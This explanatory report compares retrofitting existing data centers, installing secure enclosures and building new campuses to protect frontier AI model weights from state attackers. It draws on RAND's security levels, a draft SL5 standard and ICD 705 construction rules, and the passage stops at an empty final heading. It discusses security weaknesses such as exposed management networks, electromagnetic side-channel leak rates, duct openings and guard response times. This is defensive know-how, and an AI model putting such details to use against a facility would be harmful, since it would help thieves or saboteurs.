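# Retrofitting existing data centers or building new secure campuses for frontier AI

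## What has to be protected, and the three ways to house it

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI models of their time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train and run them in data centers, which are buildings that house computers and the electrical and cooling equipment they need. The designers of these commercial buildings planned for power cuts, fire and burglary, but much less for attacks by a major state's intelligence service. Security specialists inside and outside the AI companies now expect such services to target frontier models, and they consider the building part of the defense. A developer that agrees can upgrade an existing data center, install a prefabricated secure room in or beside one, or build a new secure site. The choice depends a good deal on what needs protection and how much of it there is.

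### Why a copied file is worth a state's effort

A frontier model is a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, a program feeds the model text and other data and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts the data well. Inference means using the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task, and it reads the weights without changing them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from work done after the initial training run, such as refining a model for particular tasks or letting it compute for longer before it answers.

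The nonprofit research organization RAND (2024) argued in *Securing AI Model Weights* for guarding the weights ahead of everything else. Producing weights takes thousands of chip-years of computing, a huge dataset and unpublished techniques. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Someone who copies the weights skips all of that and needs only the model's architecture, meaning its layout before training, and the computing to run the model. A thief might work out the architecture from the weights themselves, and RAND priced the computing at under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Lisa Thiergart (2025) added in *Security*, a conference talk, that whoever holds the weights can strip out the safety training, and that the developer then has no say in who uses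 the model or for what.

Model weights take up terabytes, so nobody can memorize or dictate them, and they are hard to smuggle through a network unnoticed. For that reason, the think tank IAPS called them "uniquely defensible assets" in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*. But a pocket-sized solid-state drive can also hold terabytes, so doors and searches matter as well as firewalls. The weights are also stored in more than one place. Training runs last for weeks or months and hardware fails along the way, so operators regularly save checkpoints from which they can restart. Each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model, as the Foundation for American Innovation noted in *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), so the storage racks need the same protection as the computing racks.

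Attackers may also want research methods, which can be worth as much to a rival as the weights and may fit in a few lines of code. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes such insights as spread across source code, documents, messages and people's heads, and says a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. A building can do comparatively little to prevent that. Attackers can also gain without stealing anything, by corrupting a training run or cutting its power at the right moment. RAND's 2024 work dealt only with stolen or copied weights, so its levels, discussed below, measure protection against theft and not sabotage.

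### From the fence to the rack

A hyperscale data center is a very large facility, usually drawing tens to hundreds of megawatts or more, run by or for a major cloud or AI company. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is one of the biggest. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, it stands on 875 acres, costs about $32 billion including the computers, and needs about as much electricity as Seattle.

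Inside the fence of such a site, a substation steps down high-voltage power from the grid. Many sites also have their own gas turbines, and Abilene relied on them before its grid connection. Diesel generators provide backup power during outages, and the plans for one of Anthropic's Project Rainier data centers list 238 of them. The cooling equipment sits next to the buildings or on their roofs. It has to be outdoors because it releases heat or water vapor into the air, and the rows of chillers are large enough that anyone with satellite images can identify an AI data center. Epoch AI concludes that hiding a site of this size is close to hopeless.

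Fiber-optic cables from outside carriers enter the building through ducts, normally at more than one point so that a single cut does not take the site offline. Operators in a control room monitor power, temperature and alarms. The software there runs pumps, valves and breakers, which makes it a target for attackers who want to stop a training run rather than copy its results. The data halls beyond the control room hold the computing racks. A current AI rack is a little over two meters tall and takes up about half a square meter of floor. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation, also known as accelerators. Technicians restart machines and update their firmware remotely through a management network, which is separate from the fast links between the GPUs. The Foundation for American Innovation would place that network in the most protected class, because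 an intruder there can spread across a whole cluster.

Only the data halls and storage hold model weights. But power cables, coolant pipes, air ducts and fiber pass through their walls, and people enter to maintain them.

"Existing data center" covers two different kinds of building. In halls for ordinary cloud computing, a rack commonly draws about 10 kilowatts, and large fans and air conditioners remove the heat. In AI halls built since about 2024, each rack draws more than 100 kilowatts. Air cannot remove that much heat from such a small space, so coolant flows through metal plates mounted on the chips and passes the heat to a water loop that leads outside. Operators of older halls can inspect network traffic as it enters and leaves the building, but in a training cluster nearly all the traffic runs between machines inside, at volumes where the usual inspection tools may not keep up.

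The two kinds pose nearly opposite problems for a security upgrade. An older cloud hall needs new power distribution and liquid cooling before it can take frontier hardware, so its owner can do the security work during the same construction. A recent AI hall already has both, but it is full of expensive machines in use, and every week of construction inside it reduces the computing time available. An ordinary security certificate is limited evidence that either kind is secure enough for frontier AI. The Foundation for American Innovation reviewed the most widely used standards, including ISO 27001, SOC 2 and several from the US standards agency NIST, and concluded that their drafters did not have AI training in mind, though many of the controls still apply.

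### Attackers, levels and accreditation

How strong the walls must be depends on who is coming. RAND's 2024 report set out five security levels, and most later work on the subject uses them. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker that the defense should be likely to stop:

| Level | Attacker it must resist |
|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies |
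| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

SL1 and SL2 deal with amateurs and less capable professionals. SL4 and SL5 differ mostly in how determined the attacker is, since the same agency can be responsible for attacks at both levels. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives rough figures for an SL5 attack: an effort comparable to 1,000 experts, years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion and using access that their state built up over decades. The document is a first draft from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that Thiergart helps lead and that includes security staff from AI companies, data center operators and former government officials.

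The levels rest on expert judgment. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and 6 people from national security agencies, and averaged their estimates of which attackers could carry out which attacks, though some of them disagreed sharply. RAND also describes its attacker classes as thresholds along a continuum. Calling a facility "SL4" therefore means that informed people would expect it to withstand a certain kind of operation, which is weaker evidence than a test result. No public record shows which levels the companies have reached. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3.

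Governments have long experience with rooms that must withstand foreign intelligence services. In the United States, such a room is called a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), and the government accredits it for handling certain intelligence. Accreditation is a responsible authority's formal decision that a facility meets the required standard and may go into use. The standard for SCIFs is a directive called ICD 705. Thiergart and colleagues base their physical requirements on parts of ICD 705, with one large change. They let the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredit the facility, rather than a government official. This spares the company a government process, but it also lets the company judge whether a building it is paying for is good enough.

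### Retrofit, secure enclosure, greenfield build

A retrofit upgrades the security of an existing building. The building may be in full use or an empty shell with no racks installed, and the difference greatly affects the cost. Either way, the site, structure, neighbors and utility connections stay the same. The AI developer often doesn't own the building. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. A developer that wants thicker walls may therefore need the owner's agreement first.

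A secure enclosure is a prefabricated room, container or module that a manufacturer builds to a security standard and a contractor installs inside or beside another building. The host building supplies power, cooling and fiber. Because the protection is built into the enclosure, the host building's own security matters less, though it still matters for preventing sabotage.

A greenfield build is a new facility on a site with no existing data center. The designers can choose how far the fence is from the building, how the walls are built and where every cable runs. The project also needs a power supply, time (Abilene is taking about two years) and thousands of construction workers from many firms, who must be vetted.

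A developer can combine these routes, for example by putting enclosures into an existing hall now and moving to a new campus later, or by filling a new campus with factory-made modules. Whichever route companies take, the SL5 Task Force wants them to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. No one builds a data center of this size from bare ground in six months, so the parts that take longest have to be in place before the decision.

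### How many megawatts need the highest protection

If SL5 had to cover every chip an AI company uses, retrofits and enclosures would hardly be worth discussing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. A single training run uses far less power.

A run of 10^26 operations that lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, needs 1.29 × 10^19 operations per second. If each accelerator delivers 0.9 × 10^15 useful operations per second, around 40 percent of the rated speed of the Nvidia Blackwell chips in an NVL72 rack, the run occupies about 14,300 accelerators. At roughly 2.1 kilowatts each, including a share of the cooling, they draw 30 megawatts.

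Other published figures lead to a similar estimate. Epoch AI converts OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts into the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip, or about 1.1 kilowatts per chip. An H100 is rated at about 10^15 operations per second. At 40 percent of that speed, the run needs 32,000 H100s and 35 megawatts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* counts server power, so cooling could push the total past 40 megawatts. The estimate based on Abilene is lower. Epoch AI puts the site's capacity at 2 × 10^21 operations per second, and its builder plans for 1.2 gigawatts. At 40 percent utilization, the run would use 1.6 percent of the site, or 19 megawatts. The run therefore needs somewhere between 20 and 45 megawatts. A developer in a hurry would double the power to finish in half the time.

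Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. This first-hand account undercuts the common assumption that frontier training fills a gigawatt campus. Anthropic has clarified that the figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

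The largest models may well be exceptions, and those are the ones a state would want above all. In a reply to backslashN, the forum user Vladimir Nesov assumes 3 × 10^26 operations for Claude Fable 5 and guesses 1.5 × 10^27 for its successor, whose training Anthropic has postponed until January 2027. By the same 90-day calculation, these outsider's guesses come to about 90 and 450 megawatts. Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4 is firmer, at 5 × 10^26 operations on the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, or around 110 megawatts of servers.

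A more basic objection is that a single run may be the wrong thing to count. Thiergart and colleagues describe the primary use of SL5 as "an AI lab approaching fully automated AI R&D". In such a company, many copies of the model work as researchers around the clock. Each copy runs inference on the protected weights and launches experiments that need their own chips. The draft standard allows those experiments to run outside the weight enclaves, the most isolated part of the network, but they stay inside the protected network and so inside secure walls.

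Research already uses far more computing than final training runs. Epoch AI reports that about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to research and development and half to inference for its products, and that at OpenAI and other developers, most of the research share goes to experiments. Half of OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts is 950 megawatts, and our 35-megawatt run would use less than 4 percent of that. Anthropic devotes a larger share of its computing to research. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of the company's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers.

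AI systems do only part of that research so far. Anthropic has said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, September 2026). AI-driven work used a smaller share of research computing, about 12 percent in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Epoch AI's median estimate of Anthropic's computing at the end of 2025 is the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s. If at least half of those served research, and 12 percent of that half ran AI-driven work, that work used roughly 71,000 H100 equivalents and nearly 80 megawatts. The figure for July was probably higher, because the fleet has grown since the end of 2025. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on computing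 and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic also uses Google and Amazon chips, whose power draw per H100 equivalent may differ from that of OpenAI's mostly Nvidia fleet.

| What sits inside the protection | Computing | Rough power |
|---|---|---|
| One run of 10^26 operations in 90 days | 14,300 Blackwell-class chips or 32,000 H100s | 20–45 MW |
| AI-driven research at Anthropic, July 2026 | at least 71,000 H100 equivalents | 80 MW or more |
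| One run of 1.5 × 10^27 operations in 90 days | about 214,000 Blackwell-class chips | 450 MW |
| All research and development at OpenAI, end of 2025 | about 870,000 H100 equivalents | 950 MW |

These figures don't account for serving customers. A company that sells access to a model has to keep the weights wherever it runs the model for customers, and a thief will choose the least protected copy. Serving the public from an SL5 facility looks difficult. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a design for protected inference but recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make it a poor fit for general use. The estimates in the table therefore apply only to a model that the developer keeps to itself, at least for a time.

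At 30 megawatts, all three routes are physically possible. The 14,300 accelerators fit in about 200 NVL72 racks, a small part of one large AI site, though an older hall limited to 10 kilowatts per rack would need more than 2,000 rack positions for the same load. At several hundred megawatts, a retrofit would require rebuilding most of a campus while its tenants wait, and an enclosure program would require dozens or hundreds of modules. A developer that expects AI to take over most of its research should plan for the larger size, even if its next training run would fit in a small part of a building it already rents.

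## What experts and site inspections say about retrofitting

Several security specialists think that existing AI data centers can't be upgraded to SL5, although a developer already renting space in one would usually rather upgrade than move. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) states this most bluntly, concluding that security able to keep out the Chinese state "can't be retrofitted". If that is right, companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on buildings that can never hold their most sensitive models. Perrigo, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, quotes Edouard Harris warning that dozens of sites could become "stranded assets".

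### One visit and more than 100 interviews

The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris founded Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on the security implications of AI. They spent a year working out what a national project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, would need to succeed, including secure buildings. They interviewed more than 100 people, including former special forces operators, intelligence officers, AI researchers and data center construction executives. The interviewees also included constitutional lawyers and export control experts, so the number who could judge whether an owner can upgrade an existing data center must be much smaller, and nearly all of them are anonymous.

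In November 2024 the brothers joined a team of former special forces operators and intelligence professionals on a visit to a working data center that housed AI clusters for a major cloud company. They later spoke to people in charge of security at other such sites. They mention visiting "data centers" but describe only this one visit.

The team found the protection uneven. Visitors would have had trouble photographing the data halls, but some weaknesses were easy to exploit. One of the operators judged that an attack costing less than $20,000 could disable a key part of the $2 billion facility, and the site's own head of security guessed that repairs would take six months to a year. These figures are rough, and Harris and Harris later called it a $10 billion facility in an interview about the visit. One operator said that simple add-ons would block the cheapest versions of the attack, and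 Harris and Harris put the cost at a few hundred thousand dollars.

The inspection revealed a serious problem that an owner can fix in an existing building. The case against retrofitting comes from the interviews and mainly concerns theft.

There is little public evidence of theft from AI data centers. The brothers told Perrigo that they had learned of one attack on a leading US company's AI data center in which the intruders stole intellectual property, but they did not name the company or say what was stolen. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025. The report also uses milder wording about the buildings, stating that AI data centers "may be unable" to withstand the most capable attackers.

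### How firm the claim is

The claim that new buildings are needed originated with one AI security expert who often works with frontier developers. This expert estimated that reaching SL4 would take at least 1.5 to 2 years and a "massive investment", so a company that began in earnest when the study came out in April 2025 would get there between late 2026 and spring 2027 at the earliest. The expert said that going from SL4 to SL5 would then almost certainly require new data centers, and several specialists in physical and personnel security agreed. None of them is quoted as saying that SL4 needs a new building, so the dispute is about SL5.

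In discussing the interviews, Harris and Harris write that owners "probably" can't retrofit data centers to SL5, but they drop the "probably" in their conclusion. The only further support they offer is that several teams were studying whether anyone could retrofit a data center to this level, and that the teams' preliminary answer was no. This sounds like the closest thing to a direct test, but Harris and Harris don't name the teams or explain what kind of building they studied, what they tried on paper, or which requirement they couldn't meet.

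The most specific reason Harris and Harris give against retrofitting is leaked signals. Running computers give off faint electromagnetic, acoustic and electrical signals, which an attacker may be able to use to work out what the machines are doing. The US government calls the study and control of such leaks TEMPEST. Some standard defenses depend on distance, and Harris and Harris argue that designers must separate the servers from the inner and outer walls, which in their view changes the footprint of the whole campus. They say flatly that existing facilities can't meet the appropriate TEMPEST standards.

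Outsiders can't check this, because the standards are classified and the brothers blacked out part of their discussion of the threat. They had good reason to withhold details of attacks that still work, but readers have to take the passage that matters most for the retrofit question largely on trust.

Edouard Harris described the problem less absolutely in The Cognitive Revolution's *Securing Superintelligence*, a podcast interview. He called the size of a data hall a "one-way door", meaning a decision that is very hard to reverse. The racks need a few feet of clear space around them, and a hall built without that space is too small. "Yeah, you can retrofit," Harris said, but it means knocking down and redesigning the facility. His argument is about cost and disruption, and it leaves out the cheaper option of removing the racks nearest the walls. In a hall measuring 60 by 30 meters, clearing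 one more meter along every wall gives up about a tenth of the floor. That loss matters when computing is scarce, but it costs far less than a new building. However, removing racks might not satisfy the classified standards.

Jeremie Harris told The Cognitive Revolution that he and his brother Edouard were "under no illusions" about having the right answer on everything. Edouard said one reason to publish was to let specialists point out mistakes.

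### Impossible, slower or dearer

"You can't retrofit security" may mean that no amount of work would be enough, that the work would take too long, or that it would cost more than building a new site. Only the first meaning rules out the existing building, because a developer can start early if the problem is time or pay more if the problem is cost.

Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich, writing for IAPS, drew on interviews and other input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. They concluded that building in security from the outset is simpler, more cost-effective and "sometimes necessary". This claim is mostly about cost, and it implies that owners can add many security features later at extra expense, but have to include some in the original design. The experts were closer to the technical question than many of Gladstone's interviewees, and the IAPS conclusion was milder.

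IAPS also noted that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centers. Without one, people can disagree about retrofitting simply because they have different requirements in mind. The US standards agency NIST has since released a first public draft of a threat and gap analysis with basic recommendations, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), but these recommendations fall far short of a test for SL5.

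Thiergart and colleagues, writing for the SL5 Task Force, want AI developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and they warn that the necessary capabilities "cannot be retrofitted on short notice". This claim is about lead time, so it doesn't rule out retrofitting an existing site if the owner starts years ahead.

More named experts are behind this statement than the others. The task force had about 40 members when Thiergart described it in May 2025. By March 2026 its technical group alone had 100 people, and a separate group of executives gave advice. Those who agreed to be named include Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer; Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's top security official; and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency.

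But Thiergart and colleagues caution that appearing on the list doesn't mean endorsing everything in the draft. The provisional list of 19 names includes the security chief of Fluidstack, an AI cloud company, but nobody listed as a current employee of Microsoft, Amazon, Google or Oracle, which own or lease much of the space in question. Several of the others run companies that sell security technology. People also tend to join a group like this because they already think SL5 is necessary. The task force's and Gladstone's conclusions may be less independent of each other than they look, since both start from RAND's 2024 levels and the field is small enough that some of the same people may have advised both.

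Much of the slow work has little to do with buildings. The task force lists hardware purchasing and organizational changes as slow, along with construction. Chipmakers need years to develop new security features, so AI companies have to request them while the chips are still being designed. Vetting staff is also slow, and the task force isn't sure that private companies can do it well enough without government help. Harris and Harris write at length about Chinese-made transformers and the small controller chips that manage servers, most of which come from a single Taiwanese company.

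A new campus would have all of these problems on its opening day, because it would use the same chips, buy transformers from the same strained market and hire from the same pool of people. Operators replace AI chips every few years, and a more secure generation can go into an old hall if the power and cooling are adequate. Thiergart said that the industry has no time to bring its supply chain home and will need "compensating controls", meaning safeguards that make up for parts nobody can fully trust. Such controls could also make up for flaws in an existing building, such as a wall in the wrong place.

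Calling a retrofit "impossible" is close to literally true for location, though only at some sites. Harris and Harris recommend sites far from cities, where attackers find it harder to watch or infiltrate a facility and where an attack on it would harm fewer bystanders. A data center in a crowded business park can't add that distance unless its owner buys the neighboring properties, but Stargate's 875 acres in Abilene already provide a good deal of it.

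### Engineers and builders who disagree

The most direct technical challenge comes from *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a post published by MIRI, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. It surveys how information can leak from AI hardware and sketches defenses for data halls already in use, combining metal enclosures, electrical filters, monitoring equipment and surprise inspections. The parts would cost roughly $35,000 to $150,000 for each group of eight racks, or 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the hardware's price at $4 million per rack.

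These numbers suggest that owners can do something about leaked signals after construction. But the estimate rests on three weeks of desk research, and no one has built a prototype. It covers parts at mass-production prices and leaves out guards and inspections. It also assumes an unusual setting, in which countries have agreed to limit AI and send inspectors to each other's data centers. A host loses if it is caught cheating even once, so the inspectors only have to make cheating too risky to try. A company guarding its own secrets, by contrast, may lose everything through a single undetected leak.

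The design also accepts a small leak of a few thousand bits per second. At 5,000 bits per second, copying a fairly small model of 70 billion parameters would take more than three years, so the weights would be reasonably safe. But a 256-bit encryption key would leak in about a twentieth of a second, and a thief with the right key might not need to copy the weights through the leak. MIRI therefore gives good reason to doubt the broadest form of Gladstone's claim, but much weaker reason to think that a retrofit could reach SL5.

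People who build data centers have a more practical objection to shielding a whole building against radio signals. The panel in Bastille's webinar *AI Data Centers & The New Security Landscape* concluded that such shielding costs too much and doesn't last, because seals wear out and every pipe and cable needs an opening. The panel included Paul Calatayud, whose consultancy was working on about a dozen AI data centers around the world. The panelists would rather listen for unauthorized transmitters, and Oracle has agreed to install such monitoring across its AI cloud sites.

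Bastille sells the monitoring equipment and Calatayud advises the company, so they have an interest in this conclusion. Their method can reveal a hidden phone or radio, but it doesn't stop ordinary servers from leaking faint signals. Still, seals wear out in new buildings too, so if the panel is right about the upkeep, a new campus would not by itself make whole-building shielding practical.

Bisnow, a property news outlet, reported from one of its conferences that industry leaders think retrofitting older data centers for AI is almost never viable. They were discussing whether these buildings can run AI hardware at all, rather than whether they can be protected from spies, so their view isn't evidence against securing a data hall recently built for AI.

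Security researchers at Lava Labs, whose work appears in SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured*, ranked the ten biggest risks to AI data centers and warned against using older data centers as a blueprint for new ones. But none of the ten risks concerns the position or thickness of walls. They include firmware, unencrypted links between chips, management networks, suppliers and slow software patches, most of which an operator can address without construction. However, the ranking covers commercial customers who share a facility, and a state attacker that ran out of easy ways in would turn to harder ones.

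An OpenAI spokesperson disputed part of the Gladstone study, telling Perrigo that its claims about the company's security "appear outdated". Those claims were a former researcher's account of software flaws that the company had left open for months, so the reply does not affect the argument about buildings. Operators who think their data halls could reach SL5 would have reason to keep quiet, since explaining why would mean describing their defenses.

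### Nobody has tried it

None of these specialists was reporting on an attempt to bring a working AI data center up to SL5. The evidence for new buildings also lacks a completed example. One former cyber operative told Harris and Harris that they knew of no ultra-secure project of this size anywhere. RAND is more confident and says that companies could build SL5 inference facilities today with proven technology. But RAND describes "purpose-built" sites and recommends starting with detailed design and prototypes, which suggests that no such facility exists yet. It doesn't say that a converted building would fail.

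Harris and Harris recommend that the US government fund or encourage quick trial projects, both new builds and retrofits, and have skilled attackers test them. They expect some or all of these projects to fall short of full security and think funders should accept that, as venture investors do. The first trials could be as small as a single chip, or eight chips with a simulated network. Trials that small would be useful for testing hardware and software, but engineers would learn little from them about walls, ducts and neighbors. To settle the retrofit question, someone would have to give up at least one real data hall temporarily.

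The brothers expect retrofits to fail but still want such trials. If the government recognizes the need for top-level security only shortly before superintelligence arrives, they write, there will be no time to build, and the country will have "no choice but to urgently retrofit key facilities".

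## Perimeter and building: what construction standards ask of an existing data hall

An urgent retrofit would probably start with walls, doors and alarms, because governments already publish detailed rules for them. Most of these rules are less demanding than one might expect, and the owner of an ordinary data hall could meet many of them without switching anything off. The ceiling requirements are harder to meet, and the rule about who built the hall is the hardest, because no one can supervise construction that finished years ago.

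### Where the rules come from

The rules are American and come in three layers. The top layer is ICD 705, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), issued by ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. It commits those agencies to one set of physical and technical requirements, partly so that one agency can use another's rooms. The second layer, ODNI's *ICS 705-1*, is a standard that applies to the same agencies. The third, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021), gives the practical detail, down to the spacing of screws. None of the three applies to an AI company that holds no government intelligence. Such a company could still build to these rules, but no agency has a reason to accredit its hall.

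Thiergart and colleagues copy "an applicable subset" of them in version 0.1 of the SL5 draft. The subset depends on whether a company wants to prevent only the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also sabotage and the theft of research ideas. Their facility chapter is a short summary, stricter than the original in a few places and vaguer in others.

In the American system, the accrediting official may accept a non-standard solution if it protects at least as well as the standard one, so an old hall rarely has to fail over a single dimension. Under the SL5 draft, though, that official works for the company. Thiergart and colleagues list it as an open question whether such self-certification gives "meaningful security assurance".

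### Fences, roads and neighbors

The specifications use the term "security in depth" for outer layers of protection that raise the chance of detecting an intruder before they reach the protected room. These layers are optional for a room in the United States, and any one of the following is enough: a fenced compound with a controlled gate, a building with its own access controls and alarms, alarmed offices around the room, or a compound with a dedicated response force. A typical hyperscale site already has at least a fence and a controlled entrance. A tenant must either run the building controls itself or have a formal agreement with whoever does.

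The construction rules for US facilities set no minimum distance from a public road or another tenant, but they direct officials to find out who else occupies the building and the buildings next door. Distance matters mainly because signals can leak from the hall, so the need for shielding depends partly on how much of the surrounding space the owner controls. A hall beside a road therefore doesn't automatically fail. Its owner can add a fence, close a parking lot or post guards, but can't increase the hall's distance from the road.

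Pipes and cables that serve other areas must not pass through the protected room unless the accrediting official approves a safeguard. In a data center with several tenants, another tenant's chilled water pipes or fiber may well run overhead or under the floor. Rerouting them requires the landlord's consent and probably an outage for that tenant.

### Walls, floor and ceiling

The protected room must be enclosed on all sides. Its walls must run from the true floor to the true ceiling, passing through any raised floor and suspended ceiling.

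How strong the walls must be depends on whether people lock secret material in approved safes when they leave ("closed storage") or leave it out in the room ("open storage"). Nobody can lock a running server in a safe, so a data hall that holds model weights is open storage. If the site has security in depth, meaning outer layers of protection around the room, the suggested wall for open storage is three layers of 16-millimeter plasterboard on studs, with sound insulation between the studs. Without security in depth, the wall also needs steel mesh or half-inch plywood. An owner may keep an existing wall of brick, concrete or cinder block if it is at least as good, so a hall with concrete walls may need no wall work. A rented cage with wire-mesh sides would need new walls.

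That standard is low for a building meant to resist a top-priority operation by a major state. In their chapters on facilities abroad, the specifications rate the mesh and plywood walls at five minutes of resistance to forced entry. The wall only has to hold until the guards arrive. Stronger designs include a vault with eight inches of reinforced concrete on every side. Thiergart and colleagues call their Red Zones "physically hardened" but don't name a wall type, so a company accrediting its own hall could choose plasterboard and still formally comply.

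Floors and ceilings must meet the same standards as walls, and in a data hall they make up most of the surface area. A hall measuring 60 by 30 meters with walls six meters high has 1,080 square meters of wall and 3,600 square meters of floor and ceiling. A concrete slab on the ground should pass, but a light metal roof probably wouldn't, and reinforcing it from below means working directly above racks, cable trays and coolant pipes. A contractor could sometimes reinforce the roof from above instead, if the frame can carry the weight. A hall on an upper story also shares its floor structure with the tenant below.

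The acoustic rules add little in a data hall. The lower of the two grades requires that loud speech be only faintly audible outside and impossible to understand. Brick or concrete walls normally achieve this, and loudspeakers playing noise near doors and ducts can cover weak spots. The original rules exempt rooms where nobody discusses secrets, while the SL5 draft applies them to every Red Zone. But the National Counterintelligence and Security Center says the rules guard against accidental overhearing, not deliberate technical interception, so they can't be relied on to stop someone recording the sound of the machines.

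### Windows, ducts and cables

The SL5 draft bans windows unless a safety code requires one, and most data halls already have none. The underlying specifications allow fixed panes, but any within 18 feet of the ground must have alarms.

Any vent or duct opening larger than 96 square inches (about 25 centimeters square) must have fixed steel bars or a grille, unless one of its sides is under six inches. Each barred duct also needs a hatch so that an inspector can check that the bars are still there. Air-cooled halls have the biggest openings. Liquid-cooled halls send most of their heat out through much narrower pipes, but metal pipes can carry signals out of the room and may need electrical breaks or grounding. If the cooling system has spare capacity, a contractor can fit the bars one duct at a time.

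Some of the rules for power and data conflict with the usual data center practice of using separate routes. Electricity should enter the room at a single point, and so should communication cables as far as possible, because each opening has to be watched. Both rules allow exceptions, and an official could reasonably accept two well-guarded entries. The rules also require someone to account for every cable and remove unused ones, or make them safe if removal isn't feasible. Tracing the cables could take weeks in a hall that has changed tenants a few times, but it wouldn't require a shutdown.

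### Doors, sensors and the five-minute clock

The original rules recommend an entry vestibule where practical, mainly to block sight and sound. Thiergart and colleagues require one at every entry and exit of a Red Zone, with interlocking doors and sensors that detect a second person slipping in behind the first. For a staff door, a contractor can build the vestibule in the corridor outside. At the loading door, the vestibule must hold a whole rack, so it must be the size of a small room, and an existing building may not have one to spare. Their draft does not resolve a conflict at fire exits, where it requires interlocking doors but people must be able to get out quickly. The original specifications treat a fire exit as a one-way door with an alarm that is always on.

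Intrusion sensors are among the easiest upgrades. Every perimeter door needs a high-security switch and a motion detector. To test the detector, someone repeatedly walks four steps at one step per second, from different directions, and the detector must respond in at least three out of four trials. The system needs 24 hours of backup power and may produce no more than one false alarm every 30 days in each alarm zone. That limit could be hard to meet in a data hall, because racks blow out a lot of hot air and alarms caused by changes in the environment count as false. A raised floor is a risk in any country if a person can crawl under it, though the specifications mention sensors under false floors only for facilities in higher-threat countries.

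The two documents differ on how fast guards must respond. The specifications set a limit of 15 minutes for closed storage and for open storage at sites with security in depth, and five minutes for open storage at other sites. Thiergart and colleagues leave out the exception for security in depth and give five minutes for open storage. On their wording, a hall full of running servers needs guards at the door within five minutes even if the site has security in depth.

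Local police can't guarantee a five-minute response in most places, so the guards have to be on site. They can cross even a large campus in that time. A square site of 875 acres, the area of Stargate's Abilene campus, measures about 2.7 kilometers from corner to corner, and a guard driving at 40 kilometers per hour covers 3.3 kilometers in five minutes. The bigger worry is that an intruder might steal a model before the guards arrive, since a pocket-sized drive can hold one. Alarms on the outer layers help most because they alert the guards before the intruder reaches the building.

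### What an owner can add, and when

No one has published a trial of these rules in a working AI data hall, so the sorting below is a judgment based on the requirements and on how such halls are laid out.

| Item | While the hall runs | Only with the hall emptied | Fixed by the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer fence, gates, building access control | Yes | | |
| Guards within 5 minutes | Yes, if based on site | | |
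| Distance from roads and neighbors | | | Yes, unless the owner can buy land |
| Walls | Existing brick or concrete may pass | New or thicker inner walls behind racks | |
| Floor and ceiling | Roof reinforced from above, if the frame can carry it | Work above or beneath racks | Strength of the frame |
| Acoustic attenuation | Yes, with seals and masking noise | | |
| Windows | Yes | | |
| Bars in ducts | Yes, one duct at a time | | |
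| Neighbors' pipes and cables | Sometimes, with outages | Where they cross above racks | |
| Vestibules at staff doors | Yes | | |
| Vestibule at the loading door | If there is space outside it | If it takes space from the hall | |
| Intrusion sensors | Yes | Under crowded raised floors | |
| Vetted workers and materials, inner surfaces | | Yes, by stripping and rebuilding | |
| Vetted workers and materials, frame and foundations | | | Yes |

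A developer can make the middle column smaller by starting early. Once a hall holds protected weights, Thiergart and colleagues require a cleared escort at all times for anyone without the highest internal clearance, including electricians and plasterers. That rule doesn't apply while the hall still serves ordinary customers, so the owner could do much of the slow work then, one row of racks at a time.

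Shielding against leaked signals would change this table a good deal, because the shielding covers the same walls, ceiling and openings with a continuous layer of metal.

### Who built the walls

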